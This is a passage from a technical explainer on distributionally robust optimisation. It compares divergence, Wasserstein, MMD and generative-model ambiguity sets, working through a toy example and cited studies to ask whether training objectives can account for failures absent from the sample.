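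In practice, people train classifiers on smoother losses, such as cross-entropy, −ln p. Hu and colleagues show that robust training can still give the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input under the training distribution. Their proof assumes that f is differentiable, that the true training distribution is known, and that the model can represent any function. The loss must also treat the classes symmetrically, and minimising it in ordinary training must give the lowest error rate. Cross-entropy and several other common losses meet both conditions.

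Suppose there are two labels, and 70 per cent of the examples at some input are labelled "yes". When the classifier is undecided, both labels have the same loss, so the worst distribution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. "Yes" still has most of the weight, so training pushes the classifier towards it. Reweighting can make the classifier less confident, but it does not reverse the decision.

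A weaker result holds for limited data and an ordinary neural network. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a model with a single numerical output, any point where robust training could settle is also one where average-loss training could settle if it used a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on large errors. With the KL penalty, for example, minimising (1/β) ln((1/n) Σᵢ exp(βℓᵢ)) is the same as minimising the average of exp(βℓᵢ). The resulting classifier can differ from the one trained on the original loss, just as θ changed with the weights in the example above. But if an example on the decision boundary keeps some weight, as it always does with KL, the steeper versions of many common losses are still designed to minimise the error rate on the training distribution.

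### Robustness to changes in known groups

Hu and colleagues attribute these results partly to letting every example have its own weight. Their alternative assumes that the data fall into categories and that only the mix of categories can change, so every example in a category has its weight multiplied by the same factor. The user chooses the categories, for example by class, subclass, or the time and place of data collection.

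For a chi-square ball of small radius δ, the worst expected loss under this assumption is

average loss + √δ × the standard deviation of the categories' average losses,

with each category weighted by its share of the data. Suppose two classifiers each make errors on 5 per cent of inputs. One spreads them evenly, while the other makes all of them in a category that contains a tenth of the data. With δ = 0.5, the worst error rate is 5 per cent for the first classifier and about 15.6 per cent for the second. Without categories, it is about 20.4 per cent for both.

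To test this, Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers by three methods, using KL balls with a radius of 0.5 for the two robust ones. In one set of experiments, they merged the classes of four datasets into fewer, broader classes and kept the original classes as subcategories. For instance, the classifier for handwritten digits had to separate two groups of digits. The table gives mean test error rates, in per cent, over 50 random splits. Each cell shows the ordinary error rate, followed by the error rate under the worst permitted mix of subcategories.

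| Dataset | Average-loss training | KL ball over examples | KL ball over subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | 19.0 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 37.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 36.4 / 62.1 | 44.2 / 66.2 | 40.7 / 50.5 |
| Letters | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Reweighting individual examples gave worse mean results than average-loss training on both measures in all four datasets. Hu and colleagues suggest that it was too sensitive to outliers. Reweighting whole subcategories reduced the worst error rate in every dataset but led to more errors overall. In a separate comparison on eight datasets, where the mix of classes changed, reweighting individual examples gave a lower worst error rate than average-loss training on only two.

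These experiments do not test unseen kinds of failure, because the training data included every subcategory. Hu and colleagues' objective multiplies each category's average loss by its number of training examples, so a category with no examples has no effect. Naming such a category could still help, because developers would then know what data to collect.

A more direct test would remove subcategories, such as individual digits, from the training data, train one model on average loss and another with reweighting, and compare their error rates on the removed subcategories. Some of these subcategories would need to share a cause with errors still in the training data, and others would need to have a different cause. KL-based training has outperformed average-loss training on shifted electricity data, but a shifted distribution need not contain a new kind of failure.

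## How do Wasserstein balls add inputs that were not sampled?

An f-divergence compares probabilities input by input and does not account for the distance between inputs. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball can contain distributions in which some probability has moved from the training examples to inputs that nobody sampled. How much this helps depends on whether the dangerous inputs are close to the training data under the chosen distance and whether the training algorithm can find them.

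### Moving probability from one input to another

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a mass m over a distance d takes m × d work. *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) defines it through transport plans, which state how much mass goes from each input to each other input. In the toy case, moving 0.01 of the mass from position 4 to position 24 takes 0.2 work, while moving it to position 5 takes only 0.01. An f-divergence is the same for both moves.

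*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) illustrates the difference between KL and Wasserstein balls with a photograph described by a histogram of its 256 grey levels. The camera has lost some contrast, so the recorded histogram is a squeezed version of the true one. The KL divergence from the recorded histogram is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for a version too dark to show much detail. Any KL ball around the recorded histogram that includes the true image therefore also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball of radius 31 includes the true image but not the dark one.

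The transport cost need not be an ordinary distance. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) wanted to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin when the underlying model is slightly wrong. They allow almost any cost function that is zero only when the mass stays where it is, and moving mass from A to B may cost more than moving it back. In supervised learning, developers can assign an infinite cost to changing a label, so that a moved input keeps its original label. This avoids pairing a model's confident, correct answer with a wrong label, provided that nearby inputs share a label.

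Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that Wasserstein balls, unlike KL and total variation balls, can include distributions with inputs that were not sampled. For total variation, this contrast holds only for the restricted version of the ball.

### The worst nearby input

For a ball of radius r around the empirical distribution, the dual formula is

worst expected loss = the minimum, over λ ≥ 0, of λr + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)].

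The formula replaces each training example zᵢ with the input z that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance from zᵢ. The maximum is taken over every input in the domain, so the objective includes losses at unseen inputs.

Blanchet and Murthy give a short proof that no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above this value. They fix any λ and call the inner maximum the adjusted loss of example i. If a transport plan moves mass from zᵢ to z, the loss at z is at most the adjusted loss plus λ times the distance moved. Averaged over the plan, the loss is therefore at most the average adjusted loss plus λ times the average distance moved, which is at most r. Under mild conditions, Blanchet and Murthy and, independently, Gao and Kleywegt proved the harder result that the best λ gives exactly the worst expected loss. The main condition is that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher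 value.

Suppose the domain consists of the six positions in the toy case and r = 0.1. At λ = 60, every example has its highest adjusted loss at its original position, and the formula gives 6 + 3.2 = 9.2. At λ = 49, the example at position 4 has its highest adjusted loss at position 24, where it is 1,000 − 49 × 20 = 20, and the formula gives 4.9 + 5.2 = 10.1. The minimum is at λ = 49.5, where this example's adjusted loss is the same at both positions. The worst expected loss is then 4.95 + 3.2 = 8.15.

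Because of this tie, the example can split. The worst distribution leaves 0.195 of the mass at position 4, moves 0.005 to position 24, and leaves the other four examples where they are. This move uses the whole radius, 0.005 × 20 = 0.1, and raises the expected loss by 0.005 × 990 = 4.95. Gao and Kleywegt prove more generally that whenever a worst distribution exists, there is one that puts weight on at most n + 1 inputs. It moves each example to a single place, except for at most one example that it splits between two.

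A Wasserstein ball does not always contain a worst distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a single training input at 0 and a loss of x − 1 for x above 1 and 0 otherwise. Moving a mass of 1/k to the point rk has a transport cost of r, the radius of the ball, and gives an expected loss of r − 1/k once rk exceeds 1. This approaches r as k grows, but no distribution in the ball reaches it, because moving a smaller mass further out always increases the loss. If the loss is x², the same move gives r²k, which grows without limit, so the worst expected loss is infinite at every positive radius. A Wasserstein ball on an unbounded domain is therefore useful only if the loss grows no faster than the transport cost.

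### How far the ball reaches

If an unseen input lies at distance d or more from every training example, each unit of mass moved there adds at least d to the Wasserstein distance. That distance can be at most the ball's radius r, so the input can receive at most r/d of the mass. The table adds one unseen input at a time to the five toy examples, with r = 0.1.

| Unseen input | Loss there | Distance from position 4 | Most mass it can receive | Worst expected loss |
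|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 102.2 |
| Position 24 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.005 | 8.15 |
| Position 50 | 5,000 | 46 | 0.0022 | 14.05 |
| Position 1,004 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 3.9 |

Under the unrestricted total variation ball of the same radius, an unseen input with a loss of 1,000 gave a worst expected loss of 103.2 wherever the input was. Under the Wasserstein ball, the worst expected loss falls quickly with distance. In the last row, the unseen input has no effect because moving mass there raises the loss by only 0.99 per unit of distance, whereas moving mass from position 3 to position 4 raises it by 7. The worst distribution therefore uses the whole radius to move mass from position 3 to position 4.

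The worst distribution thus puts extra weight on inputs where the loss rises most per unit of distance, rather than those where it is highest. Suppose the domain contains both position 24 and a position 5 with a loss of only 100. Moving mass from position 4 to position 5 raises the loss by 90 per unit of distance, compared with 49.5 for moving it to position 24. All of the extra weight therefore goes to the moderate failure at position 5, and the catastrophe at position 24 gets none until training reduces the loss at position 5 or the radius is larger.

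Still, unlike reweighting, the objective can respond to the severity of a failure outside the sample. If the loss at position 24 were a billion, the worst expected loss at radius 0.1 would be about five million. The objective can also separate two models that fit all five training examples perfectly. If one has a loss of 1,000 at position 24 and the other has none, their worst expected losses are 5 and 0, whereas every reweighting of the sample gives 0 for both. This is consistent with the argument that a sample alone cannot reveal an unseen failure, because the dual formula uses the loss at position 24, which someone must obtain by running the model there and judging the result.

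A Wasserstein ball can also give a worst-case probability of failure when the sample contains no failures. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to compute this as the highest probability, over all distributions in the ball, that a system leaves a given safe region. The worst distribution is found by moving the examples nearest to the boundary first. If every position from 6 upwards is unsafe in the toy case, the example at position 4 has to move a distance of 2, so a radius of 0.1 is enough to move 5 per cent of the probability into the unsafe region. A radius of 1 is just enough to move all of the examples at positions 4 and 3, which gives a worst-case failure probability of 40 per cent. The calculation requires knowing where the unsafe region begins, which engineers may know for the load on a bridge but usually don't for the prompts that make a language model misbehave.

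A Wasserstein distance of order p averages the pth power of the distance moved and then takes the pth root, so an input at distance d can receive at most (r/d)ᵖ of the mass. With p = 2 and r = 0.1, position 24 can receive only 0.000025 of the mass, which adds about 0.025 to the expected loss. A higher order makes the objective depend more on nearby inputs.

### Adversarial training and slope penalties

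As p grows without limit, the ball comes to contain only the distributions in which all the mass moves by at most r. The worst expected loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ max of ℓ(z) over all z within distance r of zᵢ.

This is the objective of adversarial training, which trains a model on examples slightly altered to mislead it. Kuhn and colleagues list adversarial training among the machine-learning methods that recent research has found to be deeply connected to DRO. At r = 1 in the toy case, each example moves to its worst neighbour, the losses become 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, and the average is 5.2. At r = 19 the average is 10, and at r = 20 it jumps to 208, because the example at position 4 can now move to position 24. Unlike the ordinary Wasserstein ball, which allows a little weight at any distance, adversarial training gives no weight to a failure beyond its radius.

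Gao and Kleywegt prove that robust optimisation over moved examples can nevertheless approximate the ordinary ball as closely as desired. In the toy case, we can replace each example with 40 copies, each with a weight of 0.005, and limit the average distance moved to 0.1. Moving one copy from position 4 to position 24 then uses the whole radius and gives the same 8.15 as before. Without copies, the whole example would have to move, and the average distance would be 4, which exceeds the limit. A method that moves each example as a single unit may therefore miss a distant failure that should receive a small weight.

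In some cases the new inputs disappear from the calculation. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's formula for a loss that is the maximum of several linear functions, on an unbounded domain, simplifies to

average training loss + r × the steepest slope among those functions.

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), and fixed labels, the steepest slope is the length of θ. Training against the Wasserstein ball is then the same as ordinary training with a penalty on parameter size, one of the oldest ways to reduce overfitting. For other losses, the average loss on the sample plus r times the steepest slope is still an upper bound on the expected loss in the ball, because moving mass over a total distance r cannot raise the expected loss by more than r times that slope. The toy case with position 24 reaches this bound at r = 0.1, since the steepest slope between any two of its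 positions is 49.5.

A slope penalty can affect behaviour that reweighting cannot. The earlier model outputs θx + φs, where s is 1 only if the input contains a phrase that never appears in training. Suppose every training example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, with θ = 1 and φ = 3. Suppose also that adding the phrase moves an input a distance of 1, and that no other change is allowed. At r = 0.1, the worst distribution adds the phrase to a tenth of the probability mass. The squared error on those inputs is φ² = 9, so the worst expected loss is 0.9, and training will now reduce φ towards zero.

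This training removes a harmful response to a trigger that was absent from the training sample. It works because adding the phrase moves an input only a small distance and doesn't change the correct answer. If the phrase were an instruction to double the answer, the right value of φ would be 1, and the same training would teach the model to ignore a legitimate instruction.

### The radius needed to contain the true distribution

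No KL ball around the empirical distribution contains a smooth true distribution, but a large enough Wasserstein ball does. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a result by Fournier and Guillin to find a sufficient radius. For inputs with m dimensions and large n, a radius of

(ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n)) ^ (1/max(m, 2))

gives a ball that contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the tails of the distribution shrink, and the result requires those tails to shrink at least exponentially fast. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) The radius thus shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/m when m is above 2.

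| Dimensions | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 784 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Each entry is the factor by which the sample size reduces the radius. In 100 dimensions, a million examples reduce it by only 13 per cent, and halving it would take about 10³⁰ examples. The last row uses the dimension of an MNIST image, which is 28 by 28 pixels.

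A better proof would not allow a much smaller radius. Liu, Van Parys and Lam point out that, for any true distribution with a density, the average distance between it and the empirical distribution shrinks no faster than n to the power −1/m. Turning the empirical distribution into the true one means moving all the mass from training examples to new inputs, and the mass that reaches a new input must travel at least the distance from the nearest training example. To contain the true distribution, the ball therefore needs a radius at least as large as the average distance from a new input to its nearest training example, which is large when inputs have many dimensions.

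A ball of that size allows every training example to move as far as a typical new input is from the training data, but in the most harmful direction. Such moves will often change the correct answer while the example keeps its old label. The objective then penalises the model for classifying these inputs correctly, which could make it worse on ordinary data. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the dimension that matters may be well below the number of pixels, but it is hard to know by how much.

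Giving one particular failure its true weight requires a much smaller radius. If a failure has probability 3/n and lies at distance d from the nearest training example, moving that much mass there requires a radius of 3d/n. With a million examples and a distance of 20, this is 0.00006. A very small ball can therefore include a distribution that gives an unseen failure a realistic weight, even though the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. However, the developer would have to know roughly how far away the failure is, and the loss must not rise more steeply elsewhere, because the worst-case distribution would then put the mass there instead.

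Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn regard their formula as too cautious for practical use. It makes the ball larger than necessary and does not depend on the particular data, and the worst expected loss over the ball may exceed the true expected loss even if the ball is too small to contain the true distribution. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which test different radii on data held out from training. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but if neither the training data nor the held-out data contain a failure, these methods give the same radius whether or not the failure exists. That radius may well be close to zero, because a larger one reduces accuracy somewhat and has no visible benefit.

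### Distances between texts

The distance determines which unseen failures a Wasserstein ball covers, so the developer has to choose one that places dangerous inputs near the data. For images, a small change in every pixel is a reasonable model of noise but a poor model of fog or an unfamiliar object. Blanchet and Murthy's general costs let the developer assign a low transport cost to moves toward known dangers. If moving from position 4 to position 24 cost 2 instead of 20, a radius of 0.1 would allow 0.05 of the mass to move there, and the worst expected loss would be 52.7. But a developer who sets such a cost has already identified the danger and could add it to the training data.

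Choosing a distance is harder for text. Counting the words that differ puts "how do I kill this process" close to "how do I kill this person", although they call for different answers. It also puts a harmful request far from its Icelandic translation, which should get the same answer. Measuring distance between a language model's numerical representations of the text can put translations close together, but a point near a training prompt in that space may not correspond to any text that a user could type. Some methods instead measure distance in the latent space of a generative model, the space of internal codes from which it produces examples.

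If all pairs of different inputs are equally far apart, the distance provides no basis for choosing which unsampled inputs to add. When that distance is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, and the result again depends mainly on the declared domain.

### Searching for the worst input with a neural network

The dual formula requires a maximum over all inputs for each training example. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn this into a convex optimisation problem of manageable size when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the input. A neural network's loss usually lacks this structure, so algorithms search for a high loss by gradient ascent, which changes the input in small steps that increase the objective. If the loss first falls on the way from position 4 to position 24, a search that starts at position 4 will stop before reaching the failure.

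*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) gives conditions under which this search succeeds. The method fixes λ instead of the radius and uses a transport cost such as half the squared distance. For each training example zᵢ, the algorithm looks for the input z that maximises ℓ(z) − (λ/2)‖z − zᵢ‖², then updates the model on those inputs. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and λ is larger than L, this expression has a single maximum, which gradient ascent can find.

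The same condition keeps the new input close to the old one. The expression curves downwards at a rate of at least λ − L, so its peak lies within

‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖ / (λ − L)

of the training example, where ∇ℓ(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the model fits an example well and the loss is nearly flat around it, the input hardly moves. A smaller λ would allow the search to go further, but then there may be many peaks and the algorithm can miss the worst one. The guarantee thus covers moderate changes to the data, and it says little about an isolated failure far away.

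A cheaper approximation avoids the search altogether. When an input moves by a small distance r, its loss can rise by about r times the length of its gradient. Adversarial training with a small radius is therefore close to minimising

average training loss + r × the average length of ∇ℓ(zᵢ).

The Wasserstein version of Sahu and Wells's method for fine-tuning language models likewise penalises gradients instead of searching for new prompts. Such a penalty can make a model less sensitive to small changes, but it uses only the loss and its gradient at the training examples. Raising the loss at position 24 from 1,000 to a billion would not change the penalty if the loss near the five examples stayed the same. The gradient approximation therefore cannot account for distant failures that the exact Wasserstein objective can take into account.

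The penalty Sahu and Wells use also vanishes on any example that the model fits exactly, because the gradient of their squared-error loss contains the error as a factor. The robust objective then provides no further training signal, just as with reweighting. Holding out whole types of prompt from training would help to show whether the penalty's effect carries over to more distant prompts.

### Combining transport with changes of weight

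Several ambiguity sets combine the Wasserstein distance with other measures. They differ in which new inputs they allow and how much weight those inputs can have.

A Sinkhorn ball adds a KL term to the cost of transport, measured against a reference distribution η that the user chooses. Blanchet and colleagues, drawing on work by Wang and co-authors, describe an equivalent construction in two steps. The first step blurs each training example zᵢ by spreading its mass over other inputs in proportion to

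exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε) × η(z),

where ε sets the amount of blur. The second step reweights the blurred distribution within a KL limit, keeping a total mass of 1/n for each original example. The worst distribution can therefore include any input to which η gives weight, and no others.

The amount of blur strongly affects how much mass reaches unsampled inputs. Suppose η is uniform over the six toy positions. At ε = 5, the first step sends about 0.5 per cent of the mass at position 4 to position 24; at ε = 1, it sends only about one part in a billion. The KL step can increase this share. However, a program that estimates the objective by sampling inputs from the blurred examples would almost never draw position 24 at ε = 1, so the failure would again be missing from the computation. A better reference distribution could help, but choosing one requires knowing which unseen inputs are plausible.

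Liu, Van Parys and Lam's smoothed KL sets also let mass move within a small transport distance and let the weights change within a KL radius. The transport distance can be either Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov. Under the Wasserstein distance, less mass can move the further it goes. Within a Lévy–Prokhorov distance of δ, a share δ of the mass can move anywhere, and the rest can move by at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the set can therefore put at least 1 per cent of the mass on position 24 or on an input a thousand times further away.

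Liu, Van Parys and Lam introduced the smoothing to bound the expected loss for all decisions at once. They prove that the probability of the true expected loss exceeding the bound for at least one decision shrinks at least as fast as exp(−rn), where r is the KL radius. This rate doesn't depend on the dimension or the amount of smoothing. But the theorem assumes that the true distribution stays fixed as n grows and that the domain is closed and bounded, and the user must specify that domain.

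Another option is to measure distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is 1 when two inputs are identical and, in common choices, close to 0 when they are far apart. Moving a mass m from x to y changes the distribution by an MMD of

m × √(2 − 2k(x, y)).

Moving a mass m farther increases the MMD at first, but never beyond m√2. In the toy case, with k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), a radius of 0.1 allows about 0.07 of the mass to move from position 4 to position 24, which raises the worst expected loss to at least 73. Moving the same mass to position 1,000 would give practically the same MMD. An MMD ball therefore reaches distant inputs much more easily than a Wasserstein ball, but does little to rule out implausible ones.

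In return, the radius needed to contain the true distribution does not depend on the dimension. For such a kernel, the expected squared MMD between the empirical and the true distribution is at most 1/n, so by Markov's inequality a radius of √(20/n) is enough with 95 per cent probability. For a million examples this radius is about 0.0045, which lets at least 0.3 per cent of the mass move to a distant input. That is about a thousand times the upper bound of 3/n on the probability of a failure that never occurred in a million tests. An MMD ball large enough to contain the true distribution would thus greatly exaggerate how often a distant catastrophe is likely to occur, and the worst expected loss would again depend mainly on the highest loss in the declared domain.

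Blanchet and colleagues' unified set lets each training example change both its position and its weight. If an example moves a distance d and its weight changes by a factor w, the cost is

θ₁ × w × d + θ₂ × f(w),

where f is the function that defines an f-divergence and θ₁ and θ₂ set the prices of the two changes, with 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = 1. Making movement infinitely expensive leaves a divergence ball, and making reweighting infinitely expensive leaves a Wasserstein ball. With KL, the weight of a moved example grows exponentially with its new loss, less the charge for distance.

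In the toy case with θ₁ = θ₂ = 2 and a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution uses about 5 per cent of the radius on reweighting and the rest on moving 0.0024 of the mass from position 4 to position 24. The worst expected loss is about 5.81, compared with 8.15 for the Wasserstein ball of the same radius, because the same movement now uses twice as much of the radius. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the method with 32 artificial points on a plane and a linear classifier. As they increased the radius from 0 to 0.5, the worst distribution moved more points to the wrong side of the boundary and gave more weight to those furthest on the wrong side. The new inputs all come from moving training examples, so the set reaches a distant failure only if the move fits within the radius and the search finds it.

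## How do generative models add inputs that were not sampled?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones, such as images, sentences or sequences of measurements. It learns from data which inputs are plausible, whereas a Wasserstein ball depends on a distance the developer chooses.

The DRO objective can include inputs that nobody sampled when a fitted generative model replaces the empirical distribution as the centre of a divergence ball, or when the ambiguity set consists of generative models. A generative model can also act as the adversary that selects the worst distribution inside a KL ball, but the main method of this kind only reweights the training examples.

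### A fitted distribution as the centre

A KL ball can raise the probability of any input to which its centre gives some weight. In risk management, the centre is often a specified distribution, such as a regulator's proposed model for calculating capital requirements. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) studies divergence balls around such centres. A normal distribution, for example, gives positive density to every real number, so its support includes every possible loss.

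In the toy case, a normal distribution fitted to the five training positions has a mean and variance both equal to 2. It gives positions 24 and above a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale has heavier tails, and gives those positions a total probability of about 0.0003. Five examples are far too few to show which distribution is closer to the truth.

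| Centre | Probability of position 24 or beyond | Highest probability in a KL ball, r = 0.1 | Highest probability in a chi-square ball, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted normal | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 0.0009 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Student t | 0.0003 | 0.028 | 0.0057 |

If the loss is 1,000 throughout that region, the region can contribute about 0.9 to the expected loss when the KL ball is centred on the normal distribution and about 28 when it is centred on the Student t. The training data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed tail.

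A heavy tail can also make the objective useless. Jin and colleagues show that the worst-case CVaR over a KL ball is infinite when losses are log-normal (their logarithm is normally distributed), because the KL dual formula averages an exponential of the loss and that average is infinite. For normally distributed losses, the worst-case CVaR is finite. A chi-square ball gives a finite value for log-normal losses too, but for Student t losses, whether the value is finite depends on how heavy the tail is. The cap that defines CVaR is instead too restrictive, because it excludes every distribution with a heavier tail than the centre.

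Jin and colleagues therefore construct new divergences to suit the risk measure and the tail of the centre distribution. This is useful when an insurer has good reason to assume a particular tail, but a sample with no extreme losses provides little evidence for choosing one.

For complicated models, a program usually has to draw inputs from the centre and compute the objective on them. It then reweights this generated sample instead of the original one, so an input absent from the generated sample still gets no weight. A billion draws from the fitted normal would probably include nothing beyond position 11. Drawing more inputs can keep CVaR at α = 10⁻⁶ from equalling the maximum loss, but this gives the CVaR of the fitted model, which may differ greatly from that of the true distribution.

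### A generative adversary inside a KL ball

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) presents P-DRO, a method that trains a classifier together with a generative adversary. The adversary is a language model with parameters ψ that gives a probability q_ψ(x) to each labelled sentence x. Its training raises the probability of sentences on which the classifier has a high loss, but limits the model's KL divergence from the true distribution. This limit would still allow the model to give probability to sentences that could occur in reality but are missing from the sample.

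However, the classifier never trains on such sentences. Michel and colleagues considered drawing sentences from the adversary, but the classifier would then learn from any unrealistic sentences or wrong labels it produced. They instead minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [q_ψ(xᵢ)/q_ψ₀(xᵢ)] ℓᵢ,

where q_ψ₀ is the same kind of language model fitted to the training data without any adversarial objective. The sum includes only training examples. The adversary also learns only from these, each weighted in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), as in the KL penalty with τ = 1/β. Although the adversary gives some probability to unseen sentences, the support of the training objective does not grow.

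The adversary does change how the weights can vary. Suppose the adversary in the toy case is a normal distribution and τ = 5. Ordinary KL weights are 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.57. A normal distribution fitted to the positions with these weights has a mean of 3.04, and the ratio in the formula gives the examples weights of about 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.27 and 0.44. The weight at position 3 nearly doubles because shifting a normal distribution towards position 4 also raises the weight of its neighbour. The objective is about 5.67 regardless of the loss at position 24.

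Raising the weights of similar examples together can help a group on which a classifier does badly. In one of their tests, Michel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "so ," to the start of 95 per cent of the negative training reviews and 5 per cent of the positive ones, so a classifier may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a negative review. The language model in P-DRO can learn to favour positive reviews that begin with "so ,", which raises the weight of all of them together. They report that P-DRO gives more robust classifiers than comparable methods, but the training data already contains positive reviews with the added phrase.

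### Moving through a generator's codes

A generator can also supply the distance for a Wasserstein ball. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) uses this approach to train robots for unfamiliar environments, where an environment might be an object to grasp or the background in a camera image. The method, DRAGEN, begins with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each training environment into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A third network predicts from these numbers how badly the robot's current policy will perform.

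Ren and Majumdar's algorithm changes each code by gradient ascent to increase the predicted cost minus λ times the distance moved. The decoder turns the new code into a new environment, which joins the training set. The algorithm then retrains the policy, updates the generator and repeats the process. For a robot learning to grasp mugs, the method can produce mugs with narrower openings.

The support therefore grows, and the new environments tend to be more realistic than those produced by changing individual pixels. A simulator measures the policy's true cost in each environment, so the costs do not depend only on the network's predictions. In simulated pendulum and grasping tests, the policies generalised well to environments that differed from the training data. On a physical robot, DRAGEN outperformed domain randomisation, which randomly varies features such as texture and lighting.

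The method can still miss an isolated failure. Ren and Majumdar limit how steeply the predicted cost can change between nearby codes, which helps the search but makes it hard to represent a sudden jump in cost. The autoencoder also learns its variations from the training environments. An autoencoder trained only on mugs may produce a narrower mug but is unlikely to produce a plastic bag.

### A set of generative models

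Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, search directly over the parameters of a generator instead of over a ball of distributions. The ambiguity set in their method, GAS-DRO, contains every distribution that the generator can produce while still fitting the data to a stated degree.

Their main generator is a diffusion model. During training, it adds random noise to each example over many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an example, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The reconstruction loss J(ψ) is a weighted average of the squared prediction errors, where ψ now stands for the generator's parameters. GAS-DRO then solves

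minimise over θ: the maximum, over all ψ with J(ψ) ≤ ε, of the expected loss on examples from generator ψ.

The inner search has to find a generator that produces examples with high losses. The generator's parameters affect the expected loss by changing how probable each example is. Wen and Yang therefore use a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning based on the identity

∇E[ℓ(x)] = E[ℓ(x) ∇ln P_ψ(x)].

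For a diffusion model, x includes all the intermediate steps of generation. The algorithm draws examples from the generator, computes the current model's loss on each, and then changes ψ to make the high-loss examples more probable. The experiments use proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change these probabilities.

To keep the generator within its budget, the search maximises the expected loss minus μJ(ψ). If J(ψ) exceeds ε, the algorithm raises the multiplier μ, which gives more weight to fitting the data in the next round. Otherwise it lowers μ. The search ends with an adversarial generator, which produces a new dataset for training the main model. The process then repeats.

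This search depends on the examples it draws. If the generator produces a catastrophic input with probability one in a million, 10,000 draws will miss it about 99 per cent of the time, and the policy gradient then contains no information about its loss. The search could still approach the catastrophic input gradually if losses rise as inputs get closer to it. Wen and Yang prove that the average error of the search shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the proof assumes that each round finds the best generator for the current μ. No practical algorithm guarantees this for a large neural network.

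### What the reconstruction loss guarantees

Wen and Yang justify the constraint with a bound on the reversed KL divergence, which allows the generator to have a wider support than the data distribution P₀:

KL(P₀‖P_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C.

Here R measures how well the fully noised data match the pure noise from which generation starts, and is close to zero in a well-designed diffusion model. The constant C includes −H(P₀), where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The entropy appears because

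KL(P₀‖P_ψ) = −E_P₀[ln P_ψ] − H(P₀),

and the reconstruction loss bounds only the first term on the right.

The lemma's bound gives no information if P₀ is a finite sample of continuous inputs, because both sides are infinite. If each of the five toy positions is spread evenly over an interval of width h, the entropy H is ln(5h), so −H is 0 at h = 0.2 and 4.6 at h = 0.002, and it grows without limit as the intervals shrink to points. The KL divergence from the sample to any smooth generator is also infinite, because such a generator gives each exact point zero probability.

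Wen and Yang treat P₀ inconsistently. They call it the empirical distribution in their derivation for variational autoencoders, another kind of generator, but assume it has a smooth density in the detailed proof for one form of diffusion model. With a smooth density, the lemma can give a finite bound, but J must then be an average over the true distribution, whereas the algorithm computes it on the training examples. A generator that memorised those examples could have a low loss on them and a high loss on new data. The true entropy is also unknown, so a budget such as ε = 0.015 does not correspond to a known KL radius.

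The ideal generator for a finite sample memorises it. A diffusion model best predicts the noise in a noisy training example by identifying the original example, and a model that did this perfectly would reproduce the sample. New inputs appear because the network cannot fit the sample exactly, or because ε allows a looser fit.

For text or digital images, probabilities are discrete and the entropy of a sample is finite, but the bound can still be very loose. Suppose a typical example has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the true distribution, and the sample contains 1,000 distinct examples. The reversed KL divergence between the sample and the true distribution is about 100 − ln 1,000, or 93. A likelihood ball with that radius would include distributions that put only e⁻⁹³ of their probability mass on the sample and the rest anywhere else.

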